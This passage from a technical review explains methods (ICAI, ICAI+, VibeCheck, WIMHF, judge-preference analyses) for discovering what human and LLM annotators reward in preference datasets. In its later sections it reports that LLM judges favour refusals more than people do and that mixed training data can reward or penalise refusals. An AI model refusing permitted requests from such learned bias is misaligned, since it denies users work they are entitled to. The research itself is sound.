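Here $p_o$ is the original labels and $p_M(c)$ is the labels that a language model $M$ gives when it follows the constitution $c$. Agreement is the share of labels that match. Limiting the constitution to $n$ principles keeps it short enough to read and prevents it from having a separate rule for every pair. Findeis and colleagues mostly use $n=5$.

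Nobody can try every possible list of principles, so the ICAI algorithm tests principles individually and combines the best. An invented dataset of 100 pairs can illustrate how it would test one principle. In one pair, the user asks what inflation is. The chosen response mentions a loaf of bread that cost $2.00 last year and now costs $2.10, and the rejected one gives only a definition.

1. A language model reads one pair at a time, with its label, and proposes rules of at most ten words that might explain the choice. From the inflation pair it proposes "select the response that gives a concrete example".
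2. An embedding model turns each rule into a vector that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups similar rules. The rule about concrete examples joins "includes a specific example" and "illustrates the point with an example", which came from other pairs.
3. The program keeps one rule from each group at random. In this group, "includes a specific example" survives.
4. An LLM judge reads every pair without its label, together with a batch of the surviving rules. For each rule it answers which response the rule selects, or that the rule doesn't apply. Our rule selects the chosen response in 26 pairs and the rejected one in 14, and it doesn't apply to the other 60.
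5. The program drops rules that do more harm than good or fall short of 10% coverage, and keeps the top $n$ by correct minus incorrect votes.

With $n=2$, the invented tallies might look like this:

| Select the response that… | Correct | Incorrect | Not relevant | Net | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is longer than necessary | 52 | 38 | 10 | +14 | kept |
| includes a specific example | 26 | 14 | 60 | +12 | kept |
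| sounds friendlier | 30 | 24 | 46 | +6 | ranked too low |
| corrects a false assumption in the question | 7 | 0 | 93 | +7 | applies too rarely |
| uses formal language | 15 | 21 | 64 | −6 | wrong too often |

The rule about length is right in only 58% of the pairs it applies to, compared with 65% for the rule about examples, but it ranks higher because it applies to more than twice as many pairs. The threshold removes the rule about false assumptions even though it is right in all seven pairs it applies to, and a developer might care about it more than any of the others. A lower threshold would keep it, but would also keep rules that were right seven times by luck. A rule that votes at random has a 1 in 128 chance of being right seven times out of seven, and a large run of ICAI can test 400 rules.

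ICAI uses two prompts in its first step. One asks for likely rules. The other tells the model that the annotator was looking for bad responses and asks for rules that select them. Findeis and colleagues added the second prompt because a single prompt rarely produced both flattering and unflattering explanations. For example, the model would rarely offer "is longer than necessary" unprompted, since it sounds like an odd reason to choose a response.

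An early test also shows that the procedure can describe data more accurately than the documentation does. Findeis and colleagues describe 30 artificial pairs whose labels follow three arbitrary rules: prefer cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream. The constitutions they print for this dataset favour cats, lemon and blue, and never mention green. Yet the best run recovered 97% of the labels, which would have been nearly impossible if its rule for a third of the pairs had been reversed, so the labels almost certainly favoured blue.

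### Two groups of annotators in PRISM

Findeis and colleagues also used ICAI to look for explanations of two unexplained regional differences in how annotators ranked models. The PRISM paper had reported that annotators born in one region (Group A) ranked Mistral-7b higher than other people did, and that annotators born in another region (Group B) ranked Llama-2-7b lower. Findeis and colleagues generated separate constitutions from 30 pairs in which Group A had chosen Mistral-7b over another model and 80 pairs in which Group B had rejected Llama-2-7b.

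Nearly all the principles for Group A favour short answers without repetition or unrelated information. Those for Group B are more varied. Several favour more detail, one is against a model pretending to have human emotions, and one favours "freshness and deliciousness", which presumably came from a conversation about food. An LLM judge then tried to reproduce the choices using each group's principles and using none. The figures are averages over six runs.

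| | Group A's principles | Group B's principles | No principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's 30 choices | 77% | 50% | 58% |
| Group B's 80 choices | 38% | 61% | 57% |

Each group's own principles fit its choices best, but the researchers had too few pairs to hold any back for testing, so they scored the principles on the same labels they had used to choose them. As a rough guide to the effect of this, if 100 principles voted by coin toss, the best would be right about 73% of the time on 30 pairs and about 64% on 80. Selection alone could therefore account for Group B's 61%. The result for Group A is a little more convincing, because all three constitutions that the paper prints for it ask for brevity, and coin tosses would not produce such a consistent theme.

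The way the researchers picked the pairs creates a more serious problem. Mistral-7b wrote every chosen response in Group A's set, so any consistent trait of its responses will separate chosen from rejected ones, whether or not the annotators cared about it. If its answers were usually shorter than those of its rivals, ICAI would report a preference for brevity even if Group A had liked the model for its accuracy. One could test for this by checking whether Group A also preferred shorter answers when choosing between other models.

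The case study therefore produces a plausible hypothesis about Group A but hardly tests it. Findeis and colleagues call the results possible explanations and warn that someone could pick whichever explanation supports a prejudice about a demographic group.

### Searching for what separates two models

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) deliberately looks for the habits of particular models, then tests whether those habits predict preferences. It calls each trait a "vibe" and writes it as a scale, for example from formal to friendly. The proposer, GPT-4o, sees the responses of two models but isn't told which ones users preferred, so it can't invent a justification for the winner, unlike the proposer in ICAI.

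In each round, GPT-4o reads 20 pairs in batches of five and suggests scales, and the system keeps those that come up most often. Two cheaper models then judge which response in each pair is higher on each scale. Each model judges the pair once in each order, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. The system drops a scale if the two judges barely agree beyond chance (a Cohen's kappa below 0.2) or if the scale hardly separates the models. To measure separation, let $\nu$ be +1 when model A's response is higher on the scale, −1 when model B's is higher and 0 for a tie. The system drops the scale if the average of $\nu$ over all pairs has an absolute value below 0.05.

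The system then fits two logistic regressions on the remaining scales, one to predict which model wrote which response and the other to predict which response the user preferred. It sends the pairs that the first regression gets wrong back to GPT-4o and asks for scales that aren't on the list yet. Dunlap and colleagues found that after three to five rounds, new scales no longer helped much.

VibeCheck examines why Chatbot Arena users in 2024 rated Llama-3-70b about as highly as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although it did worse on standard benchmarks. The paper found that Llama used more formatting, examples and humour, and commented on ethics much less. All of these traits were associated with winning, so they may explain part of its popularity. The associations also depend on the task. In a related analysis with a fixed list of traits, humour and emotional language were associated with winning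 on writing requests, but with losing on science and coding questions.

The search was much better at telling the models apart than at predicting what people liked:

| | Identifies the model | Predicts the preference |
|---|---|---|
| VibeCheck, one round | 69% | 60% |
| VibeCheck, three rounds | 80% | 61% |
| Ten traits that GPT-4o listed in advance | 72% | 61% |

Two further rounds raised accuracy at identifying which model wrote a response by about 11 points, and accuracy at predicting preferences by about one. A generic baseline list written by GPT-4o predicted preferences just as well. These results are expected, because only mistakes about which model wrote a response drive the search.

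The filter can remove the trait that matters most. Suppose two models make factual errors equally often, and users always prefer the correct answer when only one is correct. The average of $\nu$ for correctness is then zero, so VibeCheck would discard correctness. For a dataset with responses from many models, or from a single model, a method has to search for differences between chosen and rejected responses rather than between two models.

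### Rewriting principles that nearly work

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, June 2026) introduces ICAI+, a refinement of ICAI. ICAI collects a large pool of candidate descriptions, clusters them, and tests the remaining ones a single time. ICAI+ tests candidates as they arrive, drops weak ones early, and lets the proposer fix those that nearly work.

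The tests use a sample of 100 labelled pairs. In most runs, a principle is dropped if, after the first 50 pairs, it has applied to less than 2% of those tested. It is also dropped if it is right less than 55% of the time once it has applied more than four times. If its accuracy is between 55% and 65%, the proposer receives a few pairs in which the principle succeeded and a few in which it failed, and rewrites it to be more general and less ambiguous. The new version joins the pool and has to pass the same tests. The process continues until there are 50 principles.

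Dropping principles this early saves many calls to the judge, but it can also discard good ones. A principle whose true accuracy is 65% has almost a one in four chance of failing at its fifth vote. This matters little for a common trait, since the proposer will probably suggest it again, but a rare trait may be proposed only once.

Clifford and colleagues build the final list by repeatedly adding the principle that most improves a majority vote on the training pairs. A near copy of a principle already on the list adds little, so this avoids much of the repetition that results from ranking each principle by its own score. They use the same selection method for ordinary ICAI and ICAI+, which makes the two easy to compare.

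On AlpacaEval, the ordinary ICAI list includes rules favouring more specific hashtags and opposing unnecessary spacing. The ICAI+ list favours correct and complete information, unless too much detail obscures it, and metaphors only where they clarify a complex idea. These exceptions seem to have been added to handle pairs that an earlier version got wrong. The ICAI+ principles apply to more pairs, but they improve reconstruction of held-out labels by only about one percentage point.

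The rewriting makes the principles less useful to someone who wants to know what a dataset rewards. A developer can check a rule about hashtags by counting them. To apply a rule against detail that obscures accuracy, the judge has to decide when that happens. Under one of the rewritten principles, the judge should prefer accurate instructions unless their correctness is the main concern, in which case the judge should prioritise accuracy. Such a rule can agree with many labels and still reveal almost nothing about the annotators.

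### What the proposer misses

All of these methods rely on a model that reads very little of the data each time it proposes descriptions. Suppose a phrase like "rather than" appears in exactly one of the two responses in 2% of pairs. A proposer that reads 20 pairs has a 33% chance of encountering at least one such pair and only a 6% chance of encountering two or more, the minimum it would need to detect a pattern. ICAI's proposer can read far more pairs, but it reads each one separately. The phrase is then only one of many differences between two long texts, and the model has no record that it appeared in earlier pairs. Findeis and colleagues also tried giving the proposer five pairs at once, which helped on two of their four test datasets and hurt on the other two.

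The verifier can't make up for this. It would quickly confirm that annotators favour the phrase "rather than", but only if the proposer had suggested it.

Proposers also tend to miss differences they can't recognise. Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck with an older study in which 200 people described how answers by humans and by GPT-3.5 differed. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, but missed that GPT-3.5 may make up facts and that it answers the literal question, while people digress or answer what the asker meant. Dunlap and colleagues attribute these omissions to the proposer, GPT-4o, which had the same weaknesses. A model that doesn't recognise a false statement can't suggest falsehood as a trait. Current models are much better at spotting errors than GPT-4o was, so this gap has probably narrowed, but any model will have some blind spots.

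The principles also depend on which model proposes them. Clifford and colleagues ran ordinary ICAI on PRISM with two proposers. The principles from DeepSeek v3.1 were often about relationships and showing understanding of the user's concern. Those from GPT-4o mini were more practical, such as inviting the user to say more or giving advice on managing cash flow. The two lists reproduced held-out choices almost equally well, so comparing their accuracy couldn't have shown which explanation was better.

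A proposer that knows which response won will find a reason for any choice. When Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in AlpacaEval, one of the principles the model proposed was that the annotators liked "incorrect or nonsensical logic". This fairly described the reversed data, but because the model can justify either choice, only the votes on other pairs provide evidence for a principle. When Findeis and colleagues skipped the voting and picked principles at random, the resulting constitutions predicted the reversed labels less accurately than guessing would.

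Voting also favours general principles. A principle such as "is clearer" applies to almost every pair and, like "better written" in the sycophancy audit, means nearly the same as "good", so it collects many correct votes and ranks highly. A specific rule about a joke or a recipe applies to too few pairs to pass the coverage test. Findeis and colleagues tried to prevent this in their constitutions for individual Chatbot Arena users, using a prompt that forbade generic rules and asked for ones tied to the topic of the pair. One user's constitution still began with a rule in favour of "a clear and accurate explanation", which would suit nearly anyone.

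Better prompts and stronger models will probably reduce these problems, but the list of traits still begins with a model's guesses. Movva and colleagues consider it still difficult to extract relevant features without specifying hypotheses first. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder to find features across the whole dataset, then uses a language model to describe them.

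## Finding traits with sparse autoencoders

Movva and colleagues released *What's In My Human Feedback?* (WIMHF) in October 2025 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. WIMHF uses a *sparse autoencoder* to look for recurring differences across all the pairs at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a vector as a few active features from a larger list. The language model is needed only to name the features that the network finds.

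### Features first, names second

WIMHF is based on HypotheSAEs, which Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. HypotheSAEs looks for traits of a text that predict some outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. It learns features from the texts alone, uses a regression to pick the ones that predict the outcome, and has a language model describe only those.

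The risk is that a feature predicts the outcome but its description doesn't, because the description is inexact. The paper proves a limit on how much can go wrong. Let $Z$ be 1 if a feature is active in a text and 0 if not, let $\hat Z$ be 1 if the text fits the feature's description, and let $Y$ be the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictive strength of the feature is

$$S(Z) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]\,\big|,$$

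and the strength of the description, $S(\hat Z)$, satisfies

$$|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)| \;\le\; \frac{1-\min\{\text{precision},\ \text{recall}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat Z=0],\ \Pr[Z=0]\}}.$$

Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the feature. Recall is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the description.

Suppose headlines with an active feature win 65% of their tests and other headlines win 45%, a gap of 20 points. If precision and recall are both 95%, and the feature and the description are each absent from 90% of headlines, the right-hand side is 0.05/0.9, or about 6 points. The description must then separate winners from losers by at least 14 points. If precision is 80%, the right-hand side is 22 points, which is larger than the gap, so the result guarantees nothing. The approach therefore works as long as someone checks that the descriptions closely match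 the features.

A sparse autoencoder also takes little compute because it calculates all of its features for a text in one quick step, whereas testing a proposed trait with a language model takes one call per text. On three real datasets, 45 of the 60 traits that HypotheSAEs returned were statistically significant predictors, compared with at most 24 for any of the three older methods tested.

Researchers had mostly used sparse autoencoders to study the internal activity of language models, with mixed results. To explain why, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders may be worse than other tools at acting on known concepts, but are especially good at listing concepts nobody has thought of yet. For example, a developer can ask an LLM judge to count refusals, but would need something like a sparse autoencoder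 to find traits they hadn't thought to count.

### From two responses to a few active features

WIMHF starts with an embedding model, which turns each response into a vector of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. It then subtracts one vector from the other:

$$e_\Delta = e_{r_A} - e_{r_B}.$$

If both responses recommend hotels in Rome, the parts of the vectors that represent hotels and Rome should mostly cancel. The remainder represents how the responses differ, but none of its 1,536 numbers has a clear meaning on its own.

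The sparse autoencoder compresses this difference into a vector $z$ of 32 features and tries to rebuild it from them. Leaving out constant offsets, the two steps are

$$z = \text{BatchTopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\, e_\Delta), \qquad \hat e_\Delta = W_{\text{dec}}\, z,$$

and training adjusts both matrices to make $\|e_\Delta - \hat e_\Delta\|^2$ small. The annotators' labels play no part in this.

The BatchTopK step comes from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024). In a batch of $B$ pairs, it keeps the strongest $B \cdot K$ activations and sets the rest to zero. WIMHF uses $K=4$, so it keeps 400 activations in a batch of 100 pairs. One pair might have seven and another only one, depending on how much the responses differ. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection across the batch, so that a pair's features don't depend on the other pairs in its batch.

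The limit of about four active features makes the features possible to name, because under this limit the network reconstructs the data best if each feature represents one common difference. Without the limit, the network could spread every difference over all 32 features.

Movva and colleagues adapted the design for comparisons in two ways. One was to keep negative activations, which most sparse autoencoders set to zero. Without them, the network would need one feature for "the first response has more emojis" and another for "the second response has more emojis". WIMHF keeps the sign, so one feature covers both cases. For example, a pair might have +0.5 on a feature for lists and −0.4 on a feature for sustainability, which would mean the first response uses a list and the second brings up the environment.

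The training loss also has two parts, $L = L_8 + L_{32}$. $L_8$ measures how well the first eight features alone reconstruct the difference, and $L_{32}$ measures how well all 32 do. This encourages the first eight to represent broad differences and the other 24 to represent finer ones.

WIMHF embeds the responses without the prompt. Adding the prompt barely improved predictions of the annotators' choices on average, perhaps because a response usually reveals what the user asked. Movva and colleagues also removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics questions, because annotators may choose between those responses based on correctness, which embeddings are unlikely to represent. WIMHF's descriptions are therefore unlikely to show whether annotators rewarded correct answers.

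### Why so few features suffice

Sparse autoencoders that interpret language models often have tens of thousands of features, because they have to represent nearly anything in a huge body of text. Two responses to the same prompt share most of their content, and subtracting their embeddings removes much of it. Movva and colleagues found that the remaining differences within a dataset are specific but few. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of what embeddings can predict about the choices in six datasets.

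They also tried 16, 64 and 128 features. Going from 32 to 128 did not improve predictions of which response was preferred, and the share of features that were both well described and distinct from the others fell from 39% to 29%.

This is a good argument for using 32 features to predict choices, but a weaker one for using 32 to list everything a model might learn from the data. On Community Alignment, 32 features yielded 24 distinct traits and 128 features yielded 72, which is a smaller share but three times as many traits. With four of 32 features active per pair, the average feature is active in one pair out of eight, so a difference has to be either common or large to get a feature. WIMHF finds a few rare traits, such as answering only "yes" (3% of pairs in PRISM), but these change the whole response. A phrase like "rather than" hardly changes the embedding of a long answer, so WIMHF would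 probably miss it too.

### Naming a feature and testing the name

To name a feature, WIMHF picks five pairs at random from the 5% in which the feature is most active. GPT-5 is given these pairs with their prompts and writes a short description of the one difference they share. Like the proposer in VibeCheck, GPT-5 isn't shown which responses were preferred. The instructions rule out vague terms such as "is helpful", which excludes the near-synonyms for "good" that rank highly in Inverse Constitutional AI. Because GPT-5 has to describe the first response in each pair, many names are negations, such as "doesn't emphasize tech solutions".

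The program repeats this with different examples until it has five candidate names. To test a name $d$, a smaller model reads 300 other pairs in which the feature $j$ is active and answers which response fits the name better, with $A=+1$ for the first, −1 for the second and 0 for neither. The *fidelity* of the name is the correlation between these answers and the feature's activations:

$$\text{fidelity}(d) = \text{corr}_{\,i}\big(z_{ij},\ A(r_A^{(i)}, r_B^{(i)} \mid d)\big).$$

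WIMHF keeps the candidate with the highest fidelity, and drops the feature if this correlation isn't statistically significant after a correction for testing many features. Between 16 and 31 of the 32 features remain, depending on the dataset.

A name's fidelity can be statistically significant but still low. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, and the average fidelity was 0.33. Even a perfect name would score below 1, because the judge gives only three possible answers while activations vary in size. Still, many names must be rough summaries that fit the strongest examples better than the rest. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of activations before drawing conclusions.

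### From features to preferences

Only the last step uses the labels. For each named feature, WIMHF fits a separate logistic regression,

$$\Pr(y=1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta),$$

where $y=1$ means that the first response won and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. Both $z_j$ and $\ell_\Delta$ are rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, so a rise of one standard deviation in the feature multiplies the odds of winning by $e^{\beta_j}$. Without the control for length, features that mostly reflect length show up among the preferences. The win-rate changes below use only the sign of $z_j$.

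The regressions control for length but not for the other features. If two features overlap, their effects both include the same preference, so the effects can't be added together.

| Dataset | Trait | Win-rate change | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | avoids sexual or intimate descriptions | −14 | 9% |
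| HH-RLHF | engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | declines to give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | uses narrative prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

### How the responses were written decides what can be measured

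The named features show which preferences a dataset can measure, even without its labels. WIMHF found very different features in PRISM and Community Alignment, although both projects told annotators to start conversations about values.

In PRISM, many features concern whether and how the model engages with a question, such as whether it gives concrete information about abortion or declines to answer, and whether it offers an opinion. Three features are about whether it calls itself an AI or an assistant. In Community Alignment, the responses are fairly uniform in style but differ in subject. Some features are about values, such as tradition or social justice, and others are about luxury, food, technology or time management.

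The most likely reason is that the two projects produced their responses differently. PRISM drew its opening responses independently from 21 models, which had different habits and refusal thresholds. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues prompted a single model to write several responses at once that "represent diverse values". In the first turn of each conversation, three of the four responses came from this prompt and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama.

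The instruction made the responses differ more in content. But a response about time management doesn't represent a value in the same sense as one about religious tradition. The model seems to have partly met the request for diverse values by giving each response a different theme, which affects how to interpret the annotators' choices.

### Refusals and formatting on Chatbot Arena

The strongest preference WIMHF found on Chatbot Arena is against refusals. Their win-rate change is −31 points, which means that a response that refuses wins only about 35% of the time against one of equal length. In the pairs where the feature is most active, one response typically refuses a sexual or otherwise harmful request and the other fulfils it, and users almost always chose the one that complied. Users also tended to vote against responses that avoid sexual descriptions, and this was still true after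 Movva and colleagues removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal.

The preference for headings, lists and bold text is weaker, at +19 points, but it applies to 45% of pairs, nearly three times as many, so it could influence training more.

"Refuses user's request" is an imprecise name for this feature. The feature is active in 16% of pairs, but when Movva and colleagues asked an LLM judge to find explicit refusals, it found them in only 8.8%. So in at least 45% of the pairs where the feature is active, neither response explicitly refused. The feature presumably also responds to milder reluctance, such as adding warnings or avoiding part of a request. The figure of −31 points is an average over all of these cases, so it is weak evidence of how users treat a refusal to help with something dangerous.

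Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to requests they wrote themselves, so they unsurprisingly dislike being refused. Their votes don't show that they would want the model to comply with everyone's requests.

### Why annotators rejected sustainability

On Community Alignment, responses that emphasise sustainability have a win-rate change of −34 points, one of the largest effects in the dataset. The response pairs suggest a simpler explanation than a dislike of environmentalism among the annotators, 75% of whom place themselves in the political centre or on the left.

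One user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event. The chosen response describes a classic black tuxedo, and the rejected one opens by saying that sustainability should be at the forefront of fashion choices. Another user, a beginner, wants to build a website. One response gives advice about planning the content, and the other suggests considering the site's environmental impact first. Someone with nothing against the environment could still reject the environmental responses, because they don't address what the user asked.

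The full list of features for Community Alignment supports this explanation. Annotators also tended to reject responses that emphasised technology, community, economics, luxury, or cultural and spiritual reflection, and it's hard to think of a political outlook that is hostile to all of these. They strongly favoured practical suggestions that didn't make the question an ethical or philosophical one. Zhang and colleagues' earlier survey also supports the explanation. People chose between three responses selected to represent different values and one default answer from Llama. Americans picked the default 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

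Irrelevance may not fully explain the penalty for sustainability, which is larger than for any other theme and varied significantly with the annotators' country and politics. To find out how much irrelevance contributes, one could look only at prompts where the environment matters, such as a request for low-carbon travel. If irrelevance is the cause, the penalty should shrink or reverse. WIMHF's standard analysis can't test this because its features describe only the responses and its regression averages over all prompts. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, a June 2026 extension of HypotheSAEs, keeps the features but conditions their selection on variables the researcher chooses, which could include the type of prompt.

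The same caution applies to every label of this kind. It describes something the rejected responses had in common, but annotators may have rejected them for another trait that came with it. An even clearer example comes from PRISM, where the feature labeled "avoids personal opinions; uses a neutral, informational tone" has a win-rate change of −8 points and the one labeled "neutral, impersonal tone; avoids first-person opinions" has a change of +5. The smaller effect may be due to chance, but if both are real, the features must differ in some way that neither label mentions.

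A reward model trained on these pairs may learn to give lower scores to any response that mentions the environment, even when the user asked about it. Movva and colleagues raise this risk and suggest that developers could collect more responses designed to break the association.

### Preferences that reverse between datasets

WIMHF trains a separate autoencoder on each dataset, so its features don't match exactly across datasets. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues picked 12 interesting, widely applicable traits. An LLM judge compared the responses in 10,000 random pairs from each dataset and marked which one showed each trait more. They then calculated win-rate changes as before.

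Several preferences change direction between datasets. Flippant jokes help a response win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone is a strong advantage on Chatbot Arena but a disadvantage in PRISM, where it has the largest effect of all 12 traits. Reddit users favour critical responses that stress negative consequences, while Community Alignment annotators tend to reject them. In general, these preferences run one way in Reddit and Chatbot Arena and the opposite way in the three datasets with recruited annotators.

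The traits were chosen partly because they looked interesting, so we can't infer how common reversals are from the number among them. The datasets also differ in prompts, responses and annotators, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the annotators would agree if they had the same task.

The comparison also shows that WIMHF missed a preference on Chatbot Arena. Using a trait list compiled from several datasets, the judge found a strong preference for informality there, but none of the 22 named features for Chatbot Arena mentions jokes or an informal tone.

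Developers often train on a mixture of datasets, so opposite preferences end up in the same training run. A description of the mixture may show no preference, just as pooling harmful and innocent prompts can hide a preference about refusals. If prompts from the different sources look alike, the reward model learns neither preference because the two cancel out. If forum questions are recognisable, the model may learn to reward jokes there and penalise them elsewhere, which might be sensible for jokes but is worrying for refusals. HH-RLHF rewards refusing violent or illegal requests, so a model trained on it together with Chatbot Arena could become less safe when requests are phrased like those of Arena users. Movva and colleagues expect conflicts like these to cancel out or to have unexpected effects. Developers could easily check for them by describing each dataset separately before mixing.

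### Describing what LLM judges prefer

Developers increasingly use language models to compare responses, so it matters what those models prefer. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) applied the approach to three judges: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They combined 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and PRISM and trained one autoencoder on all of them. People and models judged the same pairs, so differences between their preferences can't come from differences in the prompts or responses, as they can when comparing datasets.

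They also compared five ways of extracting 32 features. Two use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. The two supervised methods first train a network to predict the judge's choice from the prompt and the responses, then extract features from the network's last internal layer. In the table, a feature counts as named if its description passes a significance test similar to WIMHF's. Predictive power is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

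| Method | Named features | Predictive power, GPT-5.1 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on the differences | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder on the differences (as in WIMHF) | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger autoencoder, keeping the 32 most predictive features | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Supervised network, then PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Supervised network, then sparse autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

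The autoencoder has almost as much predictive power as PCA and yields more than four times as many named features. Movva and colleagues found the same on human preferences, with an average of about 20 named features for the autoencoder and 5 for PCA. Every pair has some value on every principal component, so the pairs at the extremes of a component can differ in many ways at once. A language model looking for one shared difference then won't find it.

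The supervised methods predict judgments far better, but hardly any of their features can be named. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that the relation between embeddings and judgments must be nonlinear. They may be right, but the supervised networks also receive the prompt, which the other methods don't use, and this could explain some of the gap. In either case, the named features leave out much of what determines these judges' decisions.

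*From Weights to Words*, by Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), avoids the naming problem by naming the dimensions before finding their directions in the embedding. A language model writes reasons for choosing each option in a sample of pairs and condenses them into a few named dimensions. An LLM judge compares options on each dimension, and a regression finds the direction that best matches its judgments. Every direction therefore has a known meaning, but the method can find only dimensions that the language model proposed. For responses from language models, 15 such dimensions captured 6% of the variation in the embeddings, about a seventh of what the best 15 directions could capture. Part of this shortfall doesn't matter, because Wojtowicz and colleagues measured variation between randomly drawn responses, much of which is probably due to differences in topic.

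Wedgwood and colleagues used the features from the WIMHF-style autoencoder to compare the judges with people. As earlier work had found, the models favoured refusals more than people did. On a feature for fulfilling harmful requests, the win-rate changes for Claude and GPT-5.1 were about six points lower than for people. Other differences were new. All three models favoured responses that focus on concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes, while people leaned towards flexibility and accepting uncertainty. The models also preferred answers about emotions and empathy to answers about personal growth and resilience more strongly than people did.

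Most of these gaps are modest, and the judges have other biases that add noise. Claude picked the second response 61% of the time. The order was random, so this shouldn't favour any trait, but it makes Claude's preferences look weaker.

They then looked at about 10,000 pairs of Reddit comments with legal or academic advice, judged only by GPT-5.1. The differences were much larger. GPT-5.1 was more cautious about lawsuits and surveillance technology than Reddit users were, and it favoured longer and more formal academic advice. But the paper reports that GPT-5.1 and the Reddit users agreed on only about 30% of these pairs, compared with 70% on the general dataset. Chance agreement would be 50%, so this would mean that GPT-5.1 usually prefers the comment that Reddit users liked less, which is possible but surprising. If one set of labels had been reversed by accident, the true agreement would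 be about 70%, as on the general dataset, and the conclusions about legal and academic advice would change completely. Someone should check the labels before relying on these conclusions.

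## How well the descriptions hold up when tested

No one knows the true reasons behind the choices in a real preference dataset, so researchers can't check a description against them directly. Instead, they have tested whether a method recovers rules they planted in the data, whether its descriptions predict new choices, and whether those descriptions match the reasons people give. ICAI and WIMHF do reasonably well on the tests researchers have tried, but a description can pass most of these tests and still be wrong about why the annotators chose as they did.

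### Recovering planted rules

Findeis and colleagues first tested ICAI on three artificial datasets, each with 30 pairs and three rules. In one, the labels follow the arbitrary rules about pets, colours and ice cream. In another, they favour truthful, helpful and polite responses, and the third reverses those labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo proposed the principles, then predicted the labels with and without them. The figures are averages over six runs.

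| | No principles | ICAI's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary rules | 38% | 87% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite | 100% | 92% |
| The same labels reversed | 0% | 84% |

The principles raised the judge's score from 0% to 84% on the reversed dataset, so they clearly carry information about the labels. But this test used the same 30 pairs that had produced the principles, so it only shows that ICAI can summarise labels it has seen.

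Two of the datasets are also poor tests of whether ICAI found the right rules. When the labels favour truthful, helpful and polite responses, the judge agrees with all of them unaided, and would probably do well with almost any sensible list of principles. When those labels are reversed, the judge would recover all of them from the single instruction "select the worse response", without being told any of the rules. The arbitrary rules are a better test because the judge can't guess them. With one principle, it recovered 52% of those labels, with three 75% and with five 87%. Three principles would have been enough if each had captured a different rule, so ICAI apparently needed a few extra.

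The researchers then used real responses from AlpacaEval, with 65 pairs for finding principles and another 65 for testing them. They ran the experiment once with the original labels and once with every label reversed.

| | Original labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no principles | 73% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, ICAI's principles | 68% | 66% |
| GPT-4o, no principles, every answer reversed | 28% | 72% |
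| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no principles | 65% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, the principles GPT-4o found | 67% | 39% |

On reversed labels, the principles raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 39 points on pairs that ICAI had not used. But reversing all the answers GPT-4o gave without the principles would have raised accuracy even more. The principles may therefore work partly by making GPT-4o choose the response it would normally reject. Findeis and colleagues similarly suggest that a few principles may bring out an "opposite persona" in the model, which then behaves contrarily even on pairs that no principle covers.

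The same lists hardly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a low score can be due to the judge rather than the list. Two Claude 3 models did better, reaching 59% and 60% with a list that took GPT-4o to 70%.

A more natural test used real labels from the two subsets of HH-RLHF, harmlessness and helpfulness, with 100 pairs from each for finding principles and 1,000 for testing. Principles from each subset helped the judge on new pairs from the same subset but didn't seem to transfer well to the other. The two sets of annotators wanted different things, so ICAI had to infer which preference the labels reflected. This is an easy distinction, though, which anyone could make after reading ten pairs from each subset.

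Movva and colleagues validated WIMHF in three ways, all using real labels. A test with a planted preference would be easy to add. One could relabel Chatbot Arena so that, for example, the response with fewer questions always wins, then check whether WIMHF ranks that feature first. Planting a bias in a reward model and checking whether a method finds it would be harder, but closer to what a developer needs.

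### Predicting new choices

If a description captures what annotators favour, it should predict choices that weren't used to produce it. Movva and colleagues measure this with the AUC. For each pair of responses, a model gives the probability that the first response won. The AUC is the chance that a random pair in which the first response won gets a higher probability than a random pair in which the second won.

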